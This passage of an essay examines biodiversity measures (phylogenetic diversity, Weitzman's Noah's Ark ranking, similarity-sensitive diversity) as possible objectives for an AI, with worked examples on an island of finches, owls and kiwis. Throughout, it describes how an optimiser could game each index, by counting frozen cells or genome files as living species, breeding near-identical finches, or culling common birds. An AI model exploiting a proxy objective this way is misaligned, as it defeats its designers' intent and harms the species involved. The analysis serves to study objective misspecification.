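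The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Monitoring framework for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2025) lists four headline indicators for Goal A, which covers the state of ecosystems and species, and none of them uses an evolutionary tree. The indicators are the Red List of Ecosystems, the extent of natural ecosystems, the Red List Index, and the proportion of populations within species with an effective size above 500. Effective size is a genetic measure that is usually smaller than the head count.

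Phylogenetic measures are only in the optional groups. According to *Indicators*, a web page from the team that supports the two measures, the Phylogenetic Diversity indicator is complementary and the EDGE Index is a component indicator. The Phylogenetic Diversity indicator tracks extinction risk across the tree of life, and the EDGE Index tracks the conservation status of the most distinct species. A country can therefore meet its reporting duties without using either.

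The effective-size indicator would partly protect against an AI that kept one pair of kiwis, because a pair falls far short of 500. But read literally, the indicator is a proportion, so it would rise if the small populations died out and the large ones survived.

Governments, like AI systems, can be tempted to improve an indicator with as little effort as possible. Down To Earth's *CBD COP17*, a report on the Convention's October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, cites a UN review that found the world on course to meet only one of the framework's 23 targets by 2030. Governments that far behind would have reason to welcome a measure they could satisfy by storing specimens in a freezer.

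### What counts as present

The discussion so far assumes it is obvious whether a species is present, but the PD formula doesn't define presence. Ecologists seldom need a definition because they apply PD to species living in a particular place. For an AI, the definition determines whether the easiest way to preserve 270 million years of branch length is a forest, an aviary, a freezer or a computer file.

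If the AI moves the last kiwis into an aviary, the kiwi branch still has living members, so PD doesn't change. The Red List would class these kiwis as Extinct in the Wild. The original EDGE method left out species in that category, while EDGE2 can include them among its priorities because, as Gumbs and colleagues explain, they might recover in the wild. That reason depends on somebody intending to release them. Nobles reports that, besides valuing diversity, conservationists tend to prefer wild populations to domesticated ones and to prefer protecting species in their own habitats. PD includes neither preference, so the designer would have to add them.

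The AI might next replace the captive kiwis with frozen cells. The San Diego Frozen Zoo, which *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* describes as the first biobank, began in 1975. It now holds more than 10,000 living cell cultures, eggs, sperm and embryos from nearly 1,000 species and other taxonomic groups, with duplicates at several sites. The cells are alive, but a species that survived only as frozen cells would have no living animals, and most people would call it extinct.

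There is still a case for counting a branch that survives only as frozen cells. Scientists have cloned Przewalski's horse and the black-footed ferret, and *Genomics-informed management of ex situ populations* gives them as examples of how preserved material might help to rescue a species genetically. But both species still had living members, and a cloned mammal needs a living female to carry it. Frozen cells might keep a branch recoverable while close relatives survive and people have the skill and the will to use them. If all the relatives also survive only as frozen cells, recovery becomes much less likely, but a count of stored species would not show this.

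The samples also need good records. *Integrating Assisted Reproductive Technologies, Biobanking, and Genomic Rescue for Endangered Wildlife* warns that without information about a sample's origin and permissions, scientists may be unable to interpret it or may have no legal right to use it. The number of species in a freezer is therefore only a proxy for the number that anyone could bring back.

Cold storage needs a constant supply of liquid nitrogen, which has led some scientists to consider storing samples on the Moon. *Assessing the tolerance to room temperature and viability of freeze-dried mice spermatozoa* repeats an earlier suggestion that lunar lava tubes would be an ideal store for mammals' sperm and eggs, safe from disasters on Earth, but describes the idea as unrealistic and very expensive with current technology. In 2024 a team led by Smithsonian scientists proposed a lunar biorepository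 for frozen animal cells, in polar craters that sunlight never reaches. The repository is meant as a backup, but if an AI's definition of "present" included it, the animals on Earth could all die without PD falling.

Dead tissue is even cheaper to keep. The Smithsonian holds more than a million frozen tissue samples, which *Cryopreservation of Fish Spermatogonial Cells* describes as high quality but "not live samples". They contain DNA and are useful for research, but counting a species as present because a museum has a piece of its muscle would greatly stretch the meaning of "present".

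The cheapest option is to keep only the genome sequence. The Earth BioGenome Project aims to sequence the genomes of all known animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei. Biologists build evolutionary trees largely from sequences, so a program that took its list of species from a sequence database would calculate a PD of 270 for an island with no birds on it.

Faith's rationale makes this last step harder to rule out. If PD matters because some unknown feature might one day be useful, a sequence may preserve part of that value. Chemists might be able to make a useful venom compound from the spider's genetic code after the spider was extinct. They could not recover the behaviour that animals learn from one another, or anything the spider did in its forest. So somebody has to decide how much of a species must survive for its branch to count. A Red List assessor might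 decide this for a living bird in a cage, and whoever wrote the software might decide it for a sequence.

The people who run these programmes don't offer them as replacements for living animals. The Frozen Zoo's founders collected samples because they expected future technology to open new possibilities for conservation. *The stuff of memories* describes CryoArks, a British biobank launched in 2018 to make samples available for research, not to release resurrected species. *Genomics-informed management of ex situ populations* treats biobanks as one part of a long-term strategy that also protects animals in the wild. An AI would depart from these intentions if its objective gave a stored sample the same value as a population.

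A designer could fix this by counting a species as present only if it has a self-sustaining wild population. This would require setting a minimum population size, and the AI would have no reason to keep more birds than that.

### Does branch length predict features?

Even if every species is alive and in its own habitat, PD is useful only if long branches correspond to diverse features. The correspondence would be exact if each feature arose once, never disappeared, and appeared at a rate proportional to branch length. But features can evolve more than once, as wings did in birds and bats, and some lineages hardly change for millions of years.

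Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, called the bet on branch length the "phylogenetic gambit" and tested it on more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. For mammals and birds they used four traits: diet, body mass, time of activity and feeding height. They placed each species in a space built from these traits and measured functional diversity as the volume a set of species enclosed. Within each family and each square of a world map, they compared the sets with the highest PD against random sets of the same size and against sets chosen for functional diversity.

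On average, choosing for PD achieved 18 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice. The paper's abstract could be read to mean that the sets contained 18 per cent more functional diversity, but the formula in its methods measures a share of the possible gain. If random sets enclosed a volume of 50 and the best sets 70, a typical PD set would enclose 53.6. The average result was better than random in 88 per cent of the species pools, but it ranged from 92 per cent of the possible gain in one pool to minus 85 per cent in another, which is much worse than random choice.

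Individual sets were less reliable than the averages. When Mazel and colleagues compared single PD sets with single random ones, the PD set had more functional diversity in 64 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if PD carried no information about these traits.

The failures in the Sahara and New Guinea were small examples of Goodhart failure, with recognisable causes. In the Sahara, the cheetah lives alongside a smaller cat that is fairly closely related but has very different traits. A set chosen for PD tends to include only one of the two, and if it leaves out the cheetah, it loses an unusual large predator. New Guinea has the reverse problem. Some of its bats have similar traits even though their lineages split long ago, so maximising PD tends to mean keeping all of them, although the extra bats add little to the volume.

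Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019), in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity*, replied that this tested the wrong thing. Faith meant PD to predict features in general, and four ecological traits are a tiny sample of those. They give two examples that a study of diet and body mass would have missed: a compound in the venom of a funnel-web spider that may protect the brain after a stroke, and a substance in Tasmanian devils' milk that fights antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

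They also objected to the focus on local sets, because EDGE sets its priorities for the whole world. If each region protects only the few species that add most to its own PD, a species might never be chosen anywhere. They examined 94 threatened corals across 141 reef regions and found 22 species that no region would select unless it protected at least ten species. One of them, *Acropora plumosa*, would be selected only if a region protected at least 57. (The economist Martin Weitzman's diversity function addresses how to choose species under a limited budget.) An AI that managed each region separately could therefore succeed by its own measure in every region while these corals went extinct.

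In their published answer, Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2019) agreed that their traits were limited but denied calling for conservationists to abandon PD. They pointed out that half of their study was global and gave similar results. They called the spider and the devil exciting, but wrote that anecdotes could not replace a test. They added that it was not enough to show that related species tend to have similar traits, because their earlier work had found that choosing species for PD can do badly even when this is true.

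Later work has not removed the doubt. *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions* calls PD "only a loose proxy for functioning" and uses it alongside an estimate of functional diversity. That estimate is more uncertain than PD because it relies on imputed trait values, but it should better reflect differences in function. *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, a critical review, finds that PD has produced a huge academic literature but had limited effect on conservation practice or policy.

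Owen and colleagues seem right that four traits cannot represent every feature of a species. But their defence of PD would do little to reassure someone who gave it to an AI as its objective. If PD is valuable because it predicts features that nobody has identified, nobody can measure those features to check whether the AI is preserving them. A conservation manager who doubts the index can look at the animals and choose differently, but the AI would keep choosing the longest branches, including New Guinea's bats, whatever it left out.

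## Weitzman's diversity function: choosing species under a budget

Faith's index needs a family tree, but many things people want to keep diverse, such as power stations and car models, don't have one. In *On Diversity*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1992) showed how to calculate the diversity of any collection using only the distances between pairs of its members, where a distance is a number that measures how unlike two things are. He went on to ask how someone with a limited budget should decide which species to save. An AI with a diversity objective and finite resources would face the same decision.

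### Building diversity from distances

Weitzman's function, V, is recursive, meaning that it calculates the diversity of a collection from the diversity of smaller ones:

V(S) = max over i in S of [ V(S \ i) + d(i, S \ i) ]

Here S \ i is the collection S without member i, and d(i, S \ i) is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour among the others. For each member, the formula adds this distance to the diversity of the rest, and V, the diversity of the whole collection, is the largest of these sums. The same rule gives the diversity of the rest, and so on down to a single member, whose value somebody has to choose.

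Let the distance between two kinds of bird on the island be the millions of years since their lineages split, and let a single kind have a diversity of 0. The two finches have a diversity of 10. The owl is 60 from its nearest neighbour, a finch, so adding it gives 70. The kiwi is 100 from every other bird, so adding it brings the total to 170. Adding the birds in a different order gives the same total.

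Faith's total for these birds is 270, which is 100 more than V. The extra 100 is the time from any living bird back to the root of the tree, so it is the same for every group of birds on the island. A grey finch and an owl, for instance, have a V of 60 and a phylogenetic diversity of 160. If V assigns a single kind 100 instead of 0, the two measures agree exactly. On this tree, an AI that maximised V would therefore make the same choices as one that maximised Faith's index, and neither would raise its score by keeping more than one specimen of each kind.

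The agreement depends on the distances being ultrametric, which means that among any three of the birds, the two largest distances are equal. For example, the grey and brown finches are 10 apart, and each is 100 from the kiwi. Distances along a tree are ultrametric when its branches measure time and all the species are alive today, but distances based on body size or beak shape rarely are.

The simplest exception is three points in a line, A, B and C, with B at a distance of 1 from each end. Joining each point to its nearest neighbour gives a total length of 2. The recursion gives 3, because it can start with A and C, which are 2 apart, and then add B at a distance of 1.

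In their handbook chapter *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe object that under this rule a species can add more diversity to a larger collection than to a smaller one. In the example, C adds 1 when only B is present but 2 when both A and B are. One would expect C to add less to the larger collection, which is more likely to contain something similar already.

This flaw gives an optimiser an easy way to raise the index. Suppose A and C are finches with short and long beaks, and the distance between two finches is the difference in beak length. Breeding a finch halfway between them raises V from 2 to 3. Filling the two remaining gaps raises it to at least 4, and filling the next four raises it to at least 5. Each round needs twice as many new kinds as the last and adds another 1, so V has no upper limit. The AI could therefore keep raising V by breeding finches that differed less and less, without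 producing a beak longer than C's or shorter than A's.

### Noah's ark

Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, turned to the question of the budget. Noah's ark has limited room, and putting a species aboard stands for spending money on a project that makes the species more likely to survive. Weitzman described each species as a library and its genes as books, some of which other libraries also hold. Noah wants a simple list that tells him which species to take first, and Weitzman's answer was to rank them by:

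R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

The four terms are:

- D is the species' distinctiveness, or how much its survival would add to expected diversity.
- U is the direct value people place on the species, apart from its contribution to diversity.
- ΔP is how much the project would raise the species' probability of survival.
- C is the cost of the project.

Noah takes the species with the highest R, then the next, until he runs out of room. *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem*, a Marginal Revolution blog post written just after Weitzman's death, calls the rule "simple and sensible" and says it is unfortunate that conservationists have used it only occasionally.

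Weitzman also proved that the best plan protects some species as far as possible and gives the others only the minimum protection, with at most one species in between. This may be surprising, since spreading money around is often prudent.

The two finches show why it isn't here. Suppose the owls and kiwis are safe, both finches will die out without help, and the budget can either make one finch certain to survive or give each a probability of one half. One surviving finch keeps 60 million years of branch length, and a second adds only its own 10. Expected diversity is therefore:

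60P₁ + 60P₂ − 50P₁P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the finches' probabilities of survival. Saving one finch for certain gives 60. Splitting the budget gives 47.5, because there is a one in four chance that both finches die and the shared branch is lost. An AI with this objective would choose one finch and abandon the other.

Maximising expected diversity would also favour helping whichever finch was already safer. Marginal Revolution describes Weitzman's example of two species with survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, where the same money could raise either probability by 0.01. With the finches' branch lengths, helping the safe finch adds 0.595 million years to expected diversity, while helping the endangered one adds 0.105 million. The safe finch will almost certainly survive and preserve the shared branch, so the endangered finch contributes little beyond its own 10 million years.

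The ranking only approximates the best plan, because it scores each species once, before any have boarded. Suppose every bird left behind will drown and there is room for two species. Each species has the same D of 100, counting from the root, because each alone would preserve 100 million years of history. If costs are also equal and U is 0, the ranking gives no reason to prefer a finch and a kiwi, which would preserve 200 million years, over two finch species, which would preserve 110 million.

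Recalculating D after each boarding corrects this particular mistake. A method that takes the best next step each time is called "greedy". Hartmann and Steel (2006), in *Maximizing Phylogenetic Diversity in Biodiversity Conservation*, prove that a greedy method finds the best plan in two special cases. In the first, every species costs the same to protect and protection cuts every extinction risk by the same proportion. In the second, costs can differ, but the tree is ultrametric and each species goes extinct without protection and survives with it. Outside these cases the method can fail. In one of their examples, the best single species to protect is not part of the best pair, so a greedy Noah boards it first and misses the best pair.

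### Fifteen species of crane

Weitzman had already applied his diversity function to the world's 15 species of crane in *What to Preserve?* (1993), using distances from DNA experiments by the biologist Carey Krajewski. Krajewski had joined strands of DNA from two species and measured how easily they separated when heated, which shows how poorly they match. From more than 1,100 comparisons, Weitzman estimated that the hooded and Eurasian cranes were 7 units apart and the two African crowned cranes 86 apart. The grey crowned crane was about 376 units from the average non-crowned species.

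Weitzman also needed the probability that each species would go extinct over the next 50 years. He consulted four specialists and described the figures as best guesses. The whooping crane and the Siberian crane both had a probability of 0.35, although there were about 150 wild whooping cranes and 2,500 Siberian ones. The whooping cranes had recovered from only 16 birds in 1941 and migrated between well-protected areas, while the Siberian cranes were declining and had to fly more than 5,000 miles through countries that protected them less reliably.

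Weitzman treated a crane species as extinct if it survived only in captivity. He used a computer to calculate V for all 32,768 possible combinations of surviving species, weighted each value by the probability of that combination, and discounted future diversity by 2.5 per cent a year.

Weitzman reported two scores for each of the 15 species, and each set of scores adds up to 100. Marginal diversity is the relative gain from reducing the extinction probability by a small fixed amount, such as half a percentage point. Conservation potential is the relative gain from reducing it by a given proportion, such as a tenth. The table gives both scores for eight of the species.

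| Crane | Extinction probability | Marginal diversity | Conservation potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 0.06 | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Sandhill | 0.01 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Siberian | 0.35 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| White-naped | 0.21 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Black crowned | 0.19 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Wattled | 0.23 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| Whooping | 0.35 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Red-crowned | 0.29 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The sandhill crane was the safest of the 15 crane species, yet it came second on marginal diversity because it had no close relatives among them. The whooping crane scored poorly because it had four close relatives, at least one of which would probably survive.

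The black crowned crane was three times as likely to die out as the grey crowned crane, yet it scored lower. Weitzman explained this by imagining a transfer of one percentage point of survival probability from the black crowned crane to the grey. The chance that both survive falls from 0.7614 to 0.7600, and the chance that both die out falls by the same amount, from 0.0114 to 0.0100. Losing both would end a lineage, so the transfer raises expected diversity even though it puts the more endangered bird at greater risk.

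The paradox disappears if the cost of reducing a risk is proportional to the risk, because conservation potential is then the right score. Weitzman thought this score was the more useful one when the real costs are unknown, and it ranked the Siberian crane far above the other species. It also resembles the later EDGE2 score, since both estimate what the world would gain if a species became completely safe. But Weitzman had no firm cost data, so he could not settle which list a conservation agency should follow. An AI would face the same uncertainty, and its assumption about costs could determine whether it protected the Siberian crane or the grey crowned crane first.

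The comparison between the two crowned cranes is also less exact than it appears. Krajewski had made only a few measurements of the black crowned crane, so Weitzman filled in most of its distances from those of the grey. He reported that other reasonable ways of filling them in did not substantially change the results.

Governments were not following either list. Weitzman argued that the US government tended to wait until a species was close to extinction and then pay little attention to cost. He also studied US spending with the economist Andrew Metrick. Harvard Magazine (1999) cites the sand skink as an example of their findings. This lizard was the only member of its genus and in real danger of extinction, but less than $10,000 went to protecting it.

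### Value other than diversity

Weitzman recognised reasons other than diversity for saving a species. He wrote in the crane study that people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often really mean that it is beautiful, majestic or inspiring. He considered these qualities important but did not count them as diversity. In the ark ranking, they belong in U. He left them out of the crane calculations to keep the example simple, and said anyone could add them later "with predictable consequences".

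The effect can be large. Suppose all the island's projects have the same ΔP / C, and each kind's distinctiveness is its distance to its nearest neighbour. When U is 0, the kiwi scores 100 and the grey finch 10. Now suppose each bird alive adds 0.2 in its own right.

| Bird | D | U | D + U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey finch | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Kiwi | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| Owl | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Brown finch | 10 | 40 | 50 |

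The grey finch moves from joint last to first. It overtakes the kiwi once each bird's life is valued at more than about 0.13 million years of evolution, and the theory of diversity does not determine whether that value should be 0.1 or 0.2.

Weitzman's U assigns a value to each species as a whole. Marginal Revolution illustrates it with pandas, which are cute, and goats, which are useful. If U is a fixed amount for each species, the AI can let 699 of the 700 grey finches die without reducing it. Assigning a value to each bird gives more protection. The island then scores 370 as it stands, with 170 for diversity and 200 for the birds, compared with 170.8 if only one bird of each kind is left.

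The AI can exploit this version too, by breeding more birds to make up for losses. If the kiwis die out, the score falls by 102, but 510 extra finches restore it. Each finch adds 0.2 whether it lives in the forest or in a crowded cage. To prevent that, the designer would have to make U depend on how well each bird lived, which is much harder to measure than the number of birds.

Keeping U as a separate term helps people see which values they have included, but it does not stop the AI from trading U against diversity. Hartmann and Steel show that adding U for a species is the same as lengthening that species' own branch. To the optimiser, the grey finch with its U of 140 is the same as a bird with no U and a branch of 150 million years. Unequal values of U also make the tree's branches uneven, so the second of Hartmann and Steel's two guarantees for the greedy method no longer applies.

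Even so, Weitzman's formula is a better starting point for an AI objective than a diversity index alone, because the designer can use U to account for the birds' health or people's affection for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results still apply to anything the designer leaves out of both D and U.

### When species depend on one another

Weitzman's ranking assumes that one species' survival does not affect another's, but in nature species eat, shelter and crowd out one another. In *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014) consider the original formula more suitable for stocking a gene bank or a zoo than for managing a wild ecosystem. They note, however, that the formula has changed how New Zealand allocates some of its conservation money.

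Courtois and colleagues replace each species' own D + U with a total that includes its effects on the other species. Suppose the island's owls eat grey finches. Each percentage point added to the finches' survival raises the owls' by 0.9 points, and each point added to the owls' survival lowers the finches' by 0.1 points. With U at 0 and equal ΔP / C, the original ranking puts the owls first, by 60 to 10. The revised ranking puts the finches first, by 58.7 to 54.1, because protecting the finches also feeds the owls. They find similar reversals where species help each other, as plants and pollinators do, or compete for the same resource.

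The revision also restores an incentive to kill animals. In the original model no species reduces diversity, so an AI never gains by driving one to extinction. Suppose instead that each point added to the grey finches' chance of survival lowers the kiwis' chance by 0.2 points, perhaps because the finches take their food. The finches' score is then 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −10. Courtois and colleagues allow Noah only to protect species or leave them alone, so he would leave the finches alone. An AI that could also shoot finches would keep raising expected diversity by reducing their chance of survival until they were extinct. The plan to shoot barred owls rests on similar reasoning about competition, but stops far short of extinction.

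Courtois and colleagues prove that the best plan remains extreme if the interactions and costs are linear. Shamir (2011) reaches a different result in *An Interior Optimal Species Preservation Policy* for a species that cannot survive without another. Her example is a mushroom that grows only on the roots of pine trees. The mushroom's value depends on both species surviving, so protecting only the mushroom is worthless, and protecting only the pine gives up whatever the mushroom would add.

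Suppose fully protecting either the pine or the mushroom would use the whole budget, the pine is worth 10, and the mushroom would add 30. If p is the share spent on the pine, the expected value is 10p + 30p(1 − p), which is highest when p is two-thirds. Shamir proves that whenever the best plan splits the budget between the two, more than half goes to the pine. With linear costs, protecting the pine completely can still be best, as it would be in this example if the mushroom added 10 or less.

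Rising costs can also make it better to divide the budget among species. Courtois and colleagues cite evidence that protecting threatened Australian birds becomes more expensive as their extinction risk approaches zero. When the last few percentage points of safety are very expensive, the money may do more good if spent on other species. An AI that assumed constant costs could therefore abandon species that it would protect under more realistic assumptions.

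### Counting valued attributes

Nehring and Puppe think the trouble with Weitzman's recursion lies in starting from distances. They start instead from the attributes that people value, such as being a mammal or living in the ocean, and give each one a weight. The diversity of a collection is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one member has:

v(S) = Σ λ_A, summed over every attribute A found in S

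Here λ_A is the weight of attribute A. Each attribute counts once, however many members have it.

Their example uses whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. With invented weights, being a rhino and being a shark are worth 4 each, being a whale 1, being a mammal 3 and living in the ocean 3. Each species is then worth 7 alone, and the three together are worth 15. If the distance between two species is the weight of the attributes that one has and the other lacks, the whale is 4 from each of the others and the rhino is 7 from the shark. Weitzman's recursion starts at 7 for the rhino, adds 7 for the shark and 4 for the whale, and gives 18.

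The extra 3 comes from counting an attribute twice. Compared with the rhino, the whale appears to add ocean life, which the shark already provides. Compared with the shark, it appears to add being a mammal, which the rhino already provides. The whale adds only what is unique to whales to the pair.

Nehring and Puppe prove that Weitzman's simpler rule, which adds each newcomer's distance to its nearest neighbour, works exactly when the valued attributes form a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, any two attributes found in the same species must be nested, as mammals are within vertebrates. Biological classifications have this form, but adding "lives in the ocean" breaks it, because ocean animals include fish and some, but not all, mammals. *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies* (Nehring and Puppe, 2003) treats the line as the other basic case in which pairwise distances are enough to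 calculate diversity, provided one adds the distances between neighbours, as in the total of 2 for A, B and C.

For more complicated sets of attributes, no formula can calculate diversity from pairwise distances alone. Nehring and Puppe describe two groups of four objects, each with four yes-or-no features. In both groups, every pair differs in exactly two features, but in the first group all four objects share the same value for one feature, while in the second every feature varies. An AI using only the distances could replace the second group with the first without detecting any loss of diversity.

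Counting attributes also removes the reward for breeding finches with ever more similar beaks. A new finch adds only the weight of attributes that nothing else on the island has, and what it adds never increases as the collection grows. However, the designer has to decide which attributes matter and how much. Any group of species could share an attribute, and each group might need its own weight. Four species form 15 possible groups, counting single species, and the 15 cranes form 32,767. Restricting the attributes to a hierarchy or a line makes the task manageable, but then the AI will ignore any valued attribute that doesn't fit that structure.

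Nehring and Puppe also show that the best choice can depend on how much society discounts the future. Suppose society can save either one of the few rhino species or an unusual species with many fairly distant relatives. Saving the unusual species adds more diversity now. But all the rhinos are endangered, so the rhino species may eventually be the only one left with the attributes rhinos share. Saving it is better if the discount rate is low enough. Nehring and Puppe add the utility of consumption to the value of surviving species, so they too treat diversity as only part of what society should maximise.

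As with Faith's index, one animal with each attribute is enough, and it doesn't have to belong to the original species. If the designer values flightlessness and a keen sense of smell but forgets to give weight to being a kiwi, the AI could breed a flightless finch with a keen sense of smell and let the kiwis die out.

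## Similarity-sensitive diversity: what its maximum keeps and drops

Suppose a taxonomist decides that half of the island's 700 grey finches belong to a separate species. The birds haven't changed, but the exponential of Shannon entropy rises from 2.30 to 3.74, because Hill numbers are calculated as if any two kinds were wholly different. An AI with this objective could raise its score by more than 60 per cent just by getting people to accept the split.

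Splitting a species barely raises Faith's and Weitzman's indices, because the new species adds hardly any branch length, but both ignore population sizes. Another family of indices combines each kind's share of the total with the similarities between kinds.

### Shares and similarities together

The statistician C. R. Rao proposed an early index of this sort. Rao's quadratic entropy is the average difference between two birds picked at random, with the first put back before the second pick:

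Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the difference between kinds i and j. Q is Stirling's formula with both exponents set to 1, except that Rao's sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If any two distinct kinds differ by 1, Q is the Gini–Simpson index.

In 2012 Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a family of indices that extends the same idea to every order q. The indices use a similarity matrix Z, which gives each pair of kinds a similarity from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). For the island, we can define the similarity between two kinds as 1 − t/100, where t is their split time in millions of years.

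| Kind | Share | Similarity to grey finch | To brown finch | To owl | To kiwi | Ordinariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey finch | 0.70 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Brown finch | 0.20 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.866 |
| Owl | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Kiwi | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |

The last column is the average similarity between a bird of that kind and a bird picked at random from the whole island. Leinster calls this the kind's ordinariness and writes it (Zp)ᵢ. Brown finches make up only a fifth of the birds, but they are nearly as ordinary as grey finches because the two kinds are so similar.

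A Hill number is an average of the kinds' rarities, 1/pᵢ. The new index averages 1/(Zp)ᵢ instead:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

The sum again runs over the kinds that are present, and the values at orders 1 and infinity are again taken as limits. At order 2, the formula gives 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly picked birds, which equals 1/(1 − Q) if difference is 1 minus similarity. The island's average similarity is 0.855, so its order-2 diversity is 1.17. As an effective number, this means the four kinds of bird are hardly more diverse than a single kind by this measure.

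If all similarities between different kinds are 0, a kind's ordinariness equals its share and the formula gives the Hill numbers. Leinster proves that if two kinds have a similarity of 1 to each other and the same similarities to everything else, merging or separating them doesn't change the diversity of any order. Renaming half the grey finches therefore has no effect if the two names have a similarity of 1 in the matrix. If their similarity is 0.99, order-2 diversity rises only from 1.170 to 1.173.

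The repair depends on the similarity that somebody enters in the matrix for the new pair of names. If that similarity were 0, order-2 diversity would rise to 1.64.

### What the index rewards on the island

Making the four populations equal raises order-2 diversity from 1.17 to 2.16. This maximises the Hill numbers but not this index, because half of the birds are then finches of two very similar kinds. The index reaches its maximum of 2.46 with about 15 per cent of the birds in each finch kind, 28 per cent owls and 41 per cent kiwis.

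A population of just 25 birds comes very close to this: 4 grey finches, 4 brown finches, 7 owls and 10 kiwis.

| Order q | Island now | All 10 kiwis dead | 10 of each kind | 4, 4, 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 2.28 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 2.16 | 2.45 |
| ∞ | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 2.40 |

As with the Hill numbers, the total number of birds doesn't affect the score, so an AI could reach the last column without breeding any kiwi, by shooting 696 grey finches, 196 brown finches and 83 owls. This would leave fewer birds alive than the cull that maximises the Hill numbers, which leaves 40.

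Accounting for similarity also changes which birds the AI kills first. At order 2, killing a few members of a kind raises the index if that kind's ordinariness is above the average for all the birds, which is 0.855. Under the Hill numbers, only grey finches were common enough for killing a few to raise the index. Now brown finches are above the threshold too, but only because they resemble the grey ones.

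An instruction to keep order-2 diversity from falling protects the distinctive kinds better than the same instruction for the inverse Simpson index. If all the kiwis died, an AI would have to shoot 143 grey finches to restore order-2 diversity, compared with 34 to restore the inverse Simpson index. The brown finches, however, lose protection. If all 200 died, the inverse Simpson index would fall by 31 per cent, but order-2 diversity would fall by only about a quarter of one per cent, which the AI could make up by shooting 14 grey finches.

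Order 0 comes closest to treating the kiwis as most conservationists would. At this order, each kind contributes its share divided by its ordinariness, so the kiwis contribute 1 to the island's diversity of 2.20, although there are only 10 of them. But a single kiwi would also contribute 1.

### One maximum for every order

People who disagree about how much rare kinds should count will choose different orders, and different orders often rank two collections differently. *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (Leinster, 2009) proves that, for any list of kinds and any symmetric similarity matrix, there is a set of shares that maximises diversity at every order. The maximum is also the same at every order, and for the island it is 2.46.

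Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, gave a simpler proof, which has four steps.

1. For a fixed collection, diversity never rises as q increases. It stays constant if all the kinds present are equally ordinary, and otherwise it falls.
2. Take an order between 0 and 1 and a collection that maximises it. All the kinds in that collection must be equally ordinary. If they were not, moving a little of the total share from the most ordinary kind to the least ordinary would raise the diversity further.
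3. Repeat this for orders closer and closer to 0. The resulting collections have a limit (or at least some of them do), in which the kinds present are still equally ordinary and which maximises diversity of order 0.
4. Call that limit P and compare it with any other collection R. The order-q diversity of R is at most its order-0 diversity, by step 1. That is at most the order-0 diversity of P, which equals the order-q diversity of P because P's kinds are equally ordinary. So R can't beat P at any order.

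They also show that a collection that maximises diversity at any one order above 0 maximises it at all of them. An AI that fully maximised the index would therefore end up with the same shares whether its designer chose a low q, out of concern for rare species, or a high one. The order affects only the path the AI takes to the maximum and how much reward it gets for each step.

If similarity is not symmetric, so that kind 1 can be more similar to kind 2 than kind 2 is to kind 1, different orders can have different maximisers, and order 0 may have none. In Leinster and Meckes's two-kind example, order-0 diversity approaches 2 as one kind's share shrinks towards zero, then drops to 1 when that kind disappears. An AI maximising order-0 diversity would keep reducing that kind's share as far as it could without losing the last member.

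With a symmetric matrix, a search over subsets of kinds finds the maximiser. For each subset, one looks for weights w that satisfy

Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ wⱼ = 1 for every kind i in the subset

These equations make the kinds equally ordinary. If no weight is negative, the subset is a candidate. Its shares are proportional to its weights, and its diversity is the sum of the weights. The maximum diversity is the largest of these sums. The island's four kinds form 15 non-empty subsets, and the candidate with the largest sum contains all four, with weights of 0.38 for each finch, 0.70 for the owl and 1 for the kiwi.

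The number of subsets doubles with each additional kind. Leinster and Meckes report that an ordinary laptop solved cases with 25 kinds in a few seconds, but for 300 kinds the number of subsets has 91 digits. They show that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every case, although some matrices allow a shortcut. A designer may therefore be unable to work out in advance which kinds the best collection would contain. The AI would face the same difficulty, but it could still raise the index step by step without knowing which collection it would end up with.

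Leinster and Roff (2019), in *The maximum entropy of a metric space*, proved that the theorem also holds for a broad class of cases with infinitely many possible kinds. Their result applies to the trick of breeding finches with ever more similar beaks, which raised Weitzman's index without limit. Suppose that the shortest and longest beaks are 2 units apart, and that similarity is e^(−distance), a common way to convert distances. Finches with only those two beak lengths can reach a diversity of 1.76, and adding a kind halfway between them raises the maximum to 1.92. Diversity can never exceed 2, however many kinds the AI breeds in between. At that limit, a quarter of the birds have the shortest beak, a quarter have the longest, and the rest are spread evenly between them.

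### When the best collection lacks a kind

The maximiser keeps all four kinds on the island, but in other cases it can drop a kind. Suppose there are three kinds of finch, with short, medium and long beaks. The medium-beaked kind has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others, which have a similarity of 0.4 to each other. With equal shares of all three, order-2 diversity is 1.29. Removing the medium-beaked finches and keeping equal numbers of the other two raises it to 1.43, which the search over subsets confirms is the maximum.

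| Kinds in the subset | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | 1 | 1 |
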